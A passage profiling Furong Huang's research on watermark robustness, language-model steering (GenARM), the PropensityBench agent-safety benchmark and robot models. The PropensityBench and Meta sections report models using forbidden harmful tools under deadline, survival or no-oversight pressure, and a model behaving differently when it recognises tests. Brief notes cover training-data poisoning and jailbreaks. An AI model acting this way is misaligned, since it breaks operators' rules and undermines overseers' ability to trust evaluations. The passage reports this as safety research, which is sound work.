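Huang's group then turned to images. Developers can add an invisible watermark to a picture to show that it came from AI, and *WAVES* (An et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure how well such watermarks survive attacks. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different attacks, error rates and measures of image quality. Bang An, Mucong Ding and Tahseen Rabbani led the work on the benchmark at Maryland, and Goldstein and his student Yuxin Wen were among the co-authors.

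The team tested three watermarks on images from three datasets, using 26 kinds of disturbance that ranged from everyday changes such as compression to deliberate attacks. To score detection, the team set the detector to flag at most one in a thousand unmarked images, then measured the share of watermarked images the detector still caught. This test is strict, which is reasonable given the harm of labelling a real photograph as fake.

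Destroying a picture also destroys its watermark, so the team measured image quality too. It combined eight measures, including how closely the pixels match the original and how attractive the picture looks. A higher number on the combined scale means more damage. About a tenth of results score below 0.1, and about a tenth score above 0.9.

The table shows the average result of the top-ranked attack on each watermark. Attacks rank higher when they defeat detection with little damage to the image.

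| Watermark | Where the developer puts it | Images still detected | Damage to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | In the part of the generator that produces the final picture | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| Tree-Ring | In the random noise from which the generator starts | 49% | 0.14 |
| StegaStamp | In the finished picture | 94% | 0.33 |

StegaStamp was clearly the most robust, but its watermark can leave visible flaws. Some cruder changes cut its detection rate to about 36%, but they damaged the picture roughly twice as much. Tree-Ring, which team members Wen and Goldstein had helped invent, came second overall. All three watermarks were fairly robust to everyday changes. The team also tested whether a watermark could identify which user had made an image, and found that this became easier to disrupt as the number of possible users grew.

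These scores may overstate how robust the watermarks are, because the attackers in WAVES did not know which watermark they faced. An and colleagues suggest training watermarks on a wider range of disturbances, adding redundant information so that a damaged mark is still readable, and combining several marks in one image. They also thank the NSF's fairness programme for support, so the programme helped fund research well beyond admissions.

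A NeurIPS 2024 competition, "Erasing the Invisible", opened the test to outsiders. It had two tracks with 300 watermarked images each, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). Competitors in the "beige-box" track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its settings, while those in the "black-box" track knew neither. Some images had StegaStamp watermarks. As in WAVES, the score combined the detection rate, at one false alarm per thousand, with several measures of image quality.

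Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that the organisers received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, and that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping the quality high. This is much worse for watermarks than StegaStamp's score in WAVES suggested. The teams could check their scores up to five times a day, and a real attacker might not get such feedback. But the black-box result is still striking, because the teams in that track started with no knowledge of the watermarks.

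The WAVES and competition results cover watermarks and attacks from 2024 and earlier. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind and describes a newer toolkit, MarkDiffusion, that also measures robustness. Despite better testing, watermark robustness was still an open research question at the end of 2025. A surviving watermark is still good evidence that an image came from AI, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the image is real.

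Huang and Goldstein also studied attacks on the data that AI systems learn from. According to TRAILS, they and their students showed in 2024 that as few as 50 doctored training examples could cause an image-describing model to give false but persuasive answers. Huang's group has studied jailbreaks, prompts that lead a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

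## Tests of language models, agents and robots since 2025

Most of Huang's robustness work dealt with attackers who altered an image, an observation or a training example. Much of her work since 2025 is about how AI systems behave when nobody is attacking them. Her group has worked with industry partners to develop a way to steer a language model as it writes, a test of whether AI agents break safety rules, and two models that guide robot arms.

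### Steering a language model as it writes

Developers usually align a language model by training it further on human preferences. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and trains the model to favour the better answers. This takes a lot of computing power for a large model and has to be repeated for each new set of preferences. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with a second model, called a reward model.

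A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most reward models learn to score only finished answers. Earlier steering methods therefore either applied them to unfinished text, which made the scores unreliable, or drafted a continuation for every candidate token, which was slow. GenARM's reward model scores each possible next token directly. An answer's score is the sum of its token scores, and the model is trained to give the better answer in each pair a higher total. Training uses the same kind of data as DPO, so nobody has to label individual tokens.

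At each step, GenARM combines the two models' probabilities:

P(next token) ∝ P_base × P_reward^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence.

Suppose someone asks how to deal with people who disagree with them, and the next word can only be "ignore" or "respect". The base model gives "ignore" a probability of 60% and "respect" 40%, while the reward model gives them 10% and 90%. With β at 1, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each word gives 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to 14% and 86%. With β at 2, the reward model has less influence and the result is 33% and 67%.

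Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of reward model can represent any preferences over whole answers that an ordinary reward model can. But in their theorem, the probabilities are rescaled once for the whole answer, while GenARM rescales them after every token. These generally give different results, so GenARM only approximates the procedure in the theorem.

The main test used a base model and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 prompts with those of a DPO-trained version of the same base model. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means equal quality.

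| Steering method | Score against DPO | Seconds to write 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |

With only 300 prompts, a lead of 1.4 points could easily be chance, so GenARM matched DPO but did not clearly beat it. Its advantage over the other steering methods is much larger. One of them, Transfer-Q, came from Huang's group earlier in 2024.

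The timings leave out DPO, which would probably be faster because a DPO-trained model runs alone. GenARM runs two models for every token, which roughly doubles the computation when they are the same size. The method makes more sense when a small reward model guides a large language model. In a second test, a reward model with 7 billion parameters guided a model with 70 billion, which adds only about a tenth to the computation. This achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the larger model, without training that model.

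GenARM can also balance several preferences by using a reward model for each and letting the user adjust their weights. Xu and colleagues asked models how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. A model trained only to be helpful gave instructions, and one trained only to be harmless discouraged the idea. GenARM, weighting both aims equally, warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account. One drawback is that GenARM needs a separate reward model for each preference. Later methods such as *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) try to handle several preferences with a single reward model.

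Yuancheng Xu, a Maryland student, did this work during an internship at JPMorgan Chase. The last author, Sumitra Ganesh, was in the bank's AI research group. The paper lists Huang's affiliations as her university and Capital One, another bank.

### Testing whether agents break safety rules

By 2025 Xu was at Netflix and his co-author Udari Madhushani Sehwag was at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. They worked with Huang again on *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agents' behaviour. It measures a model's propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when it has the means to do something dangerous, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do.

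Each scenario gives the model a job and two tools, one safe and one harmful, that can supposedly complete it. For instance, the harmful tool might get access to a computer's logs by forcibly raising the agent's own permissions. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so they cause no real harm.

The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the system is at fault, not its request. It can try again, give up, or break the rule. If it gives up or hasn't used the harmful tool after 12 turns, it receives a message that adds pressure. A full run includes twelve such messages, whose senders range from automated systems to senior executives, and can last 156 turns.

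The pressure takes six forms: tight deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, and hints that nobody is watching. Combining these with 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tests, which use 6,648 tools. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. A model's score is the share of tests in which it uses the harmful tool at least once.

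| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models tested | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

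How well a model behaved without pressure was a poor guide to how it behaved under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same score without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool over six times as often. When the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so a lack of knowledge of the rules does not explain why they used it.

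The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of the pressure. A test without pressure ends after at most 12 turns, while a full run gives the model up to 13 times as many chances to break the rule, and the safe tool keeps failing. A fairer control would send neutral messages over the same number of turns.

Comparing the names is a cleaner test, because the tool's function and the warning about its effects stay the same. Giving the harmful tool a harmless name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. This is strong evidence that some models respond more to alarming words than to the consequences described in their instructions.

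The results show that an explicit ban may not stop a model from doing something harmful, and they let developers compare models under identical conditions. A developer could respond by removing a dangerous tool or requiring human approval before an agent can use it. The percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents cause harm, because few real agents face a safe tool that never works and a dozen increasingly urgent messages. Sehwag and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated tools are less realistic than real ones.

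According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), Meta used PropensityBench to test Muse Spark, a model that handles text, images, video and audio, before releasing it. The university gives no score. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, does not list PropensityBench in its summary tables, which cover only some of Meta's tests.

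Meta's report also raises the problem that a model may recognise any test of this kind. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had previously examined. Meta then found evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly external ones with publicly available materials. PropensityBench is also public, so a model could score low on it because it is safe or because it has recognised the test.

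The models in the 2025 study are now old, but large differences between models persisted into 2026. On Agentic Misalignment, another test of harmful behaviour by agents, Meta reports scores of 47.7 for Muse Spark, 51.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and zero for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Showing a robot its own past movements

Huang's robotics work deals with a more basic kind of reliability, which is whether a robot follows instructions when the objects or surroundings change. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces the robot's next movement. The model often receives only the current image, so it has little information about the robot's earlier movements.

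Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *TraceVLA*, address this by drawing the recent movement onto the image. Ruijie Zheng and Yongyuan Liang had both worked with Huang on defending agents from attack. Zheng did this project as an intern at Microsoft Research, with Jianwei Yang, Andrey Kolobov and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft and Hal Daumé III of Maryland among the co-authors. The method has four steps:

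1. **Track.** Software follows a grid of 40 by 40 points through the last few camera images.
2. **Select.** It discards points that have hardly moved, such as those in the background, and picks five of the rest at random.
3. **Draw.** It draws the paths of these five points as coloured lines on a copy of the current image.
4. **Act.** The model receives both the marked and the unmarked image, in case the lines hide something important, and chooses a movement.

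To save time, the software searches the full grid only occasionally and otherwise follows just the five points. The whole procedure adds about 0.04 seconds to each step on a powerful graphics processor. During training, the team sometimes left out the lines so that the robot could still work if the tracking failed.

The team started with OpenVLA, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on 150,000 recordings of robots at work, marked with lines. In simulated tests with a Google robot, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 47.7%. The abstract calls this a 10% improvement, but the detailed results show a gain of 7.5 percentage points. Further training on the same recordings without the lines gained only 1.1 points, so the lines account for most of the improvement. Showing the model six full images made it worse, probably because the images were nearly identical, which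 made it harder for the model to pick out what had changed.

TraceVLA's lead over the best alternative was small. RT-1-X, a far smaller model, scored 45.8%, only 1.9 points lower.

The tests on a real robot arm gave a clearer result. The team recorded 30 demonstrations of each training task, one of which was putting an eggplant in a pot. When the team then asked the robot to put corn in the pot instead, TraceVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and OpenVLA in 1. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Another new task was to place a banana to the right of a plate. OpenVLA put it on the plate, as in its training examples, while TraceVLA failed only when it didn't grasp the banana properly.

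### World models and the robot laboratory

TraceVLA uses lines to show where a robot has been. A later project predicts where the robot and the objects around it should go next. Huang calls this kind of system a world model. Many researchers use the term for systems that generate images or video, but she told the University of Maryland that she means a way to "anticipate the consequences of actions". She wants these models to learn from limited data.

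*TraceGen* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that predicts movement and ignores appearance. The model takes one image with depth information and an instruction, and predicts the three-dimensional paths of 400 points over 32 time steps. Standard robot software then converts these paths into movements of the arm's joints. Because the model does not draw textures and backgrounds, it runs more than 50 times as fast as large video-based systems. The paper was accepted for CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference.

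TraceGen fits Huang's definition only loosely. It predicts how a scene should move to complete a task, but it doesn't take a proposed action and predict the result, so a robot could not use it directly to compare two actions and reject the more dangerous one.

Lee and colleagues trained a model on videos of both people and robots, because videos of people are far more plentiful than videos of robots. They extracted movement paths from 123,000 videos and corrected for camera motion and differences in speed. They then gave the model a few demonstrations of each new task and tested it on a real robot arm. The table compares it with an identical model that was not trained on the 123,000 videos.

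| Task | Without the large collection, 5 robot videos | TraceGen, 5 robot videos | TraceGen, 15 robot videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold clothes | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Put a ball in a box | 0/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Place a block on a target | 0/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Total | 10/40 | 32/40 | 33/40 |

The large collection clearly helped, because the other model could only fold clothes. The small differences in results between 5 and 15 videos mean little with ten attempts per task.

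In a harder test, the team replaced the robot videos with five phone videos of a person doing each task in a different place. Each clip lasted three or four seconds. TraceGen succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, and the model trained without the large collection failed every time. This result is probably the most useful because almost anyone can film such a video, while demonstrating a task on a robot takes equipment and skill.

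The comparison with video-based systems is less even, because TraceGen had five examples of each task while the largest video systems, which were impractical to retrain, had none. Lee and colleagues also report that TraceGen sometimes predicts physically impossible movements in new surroundings, and that its paths can be too coarse for delicate work.

Huang's new laboratory gives her group a place for more tests of this kind. It has robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile robots with arms. Her students previously worked in different locations and met mostly online. In one project, a robot explores a building without a map, using cameras and other sensors to build its own picture of it. Huang thinks this could be useful in places too dangerous for people. The Maryland Robotics Center describes general-purpose models for many kinds of robot as a central focus of her current work.

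### Her public views on AI safety

Huang's public statements on safety are mostly about misuse and predictability. In the university interview, she mentions concerns that people could use advanced models to get into sensitive systems or for other harmful purposes. She wants developers to prevent such misuse and build models whose workings people can interpret. She considers these questions important for society as well as computer science.

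Her recent research bears more directly on predictability than on misuse. PropensityBench tests whether an agent will break its instructions, not whether a criminal can use it. GenARM could help with either problem, but it can be used to serve anyone's preferences, so a reward model trained to favour harmful answers would steer a language model towards them. The method's flexibility fits the title of a talk Huang gave at an alignment workshop in Singapore in April 2025, "Aligning AI on the Fly".

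When the university announced Meta's use of PropensityBench, Huang said that knowing what models "are inclined to do" is essential for deploying them responsibly. In the paper, she and her co-authors call tests of propensity a prerequisite for deploying the most advanced AI systems safely, and warn that failures in areas such as biosecurity could be catastrophic. They do not say whether governments should require such tests. In the interview and in her comments on PropensityBench, Huang takes no position on AI regulation or on whether AI could threaten human survival.
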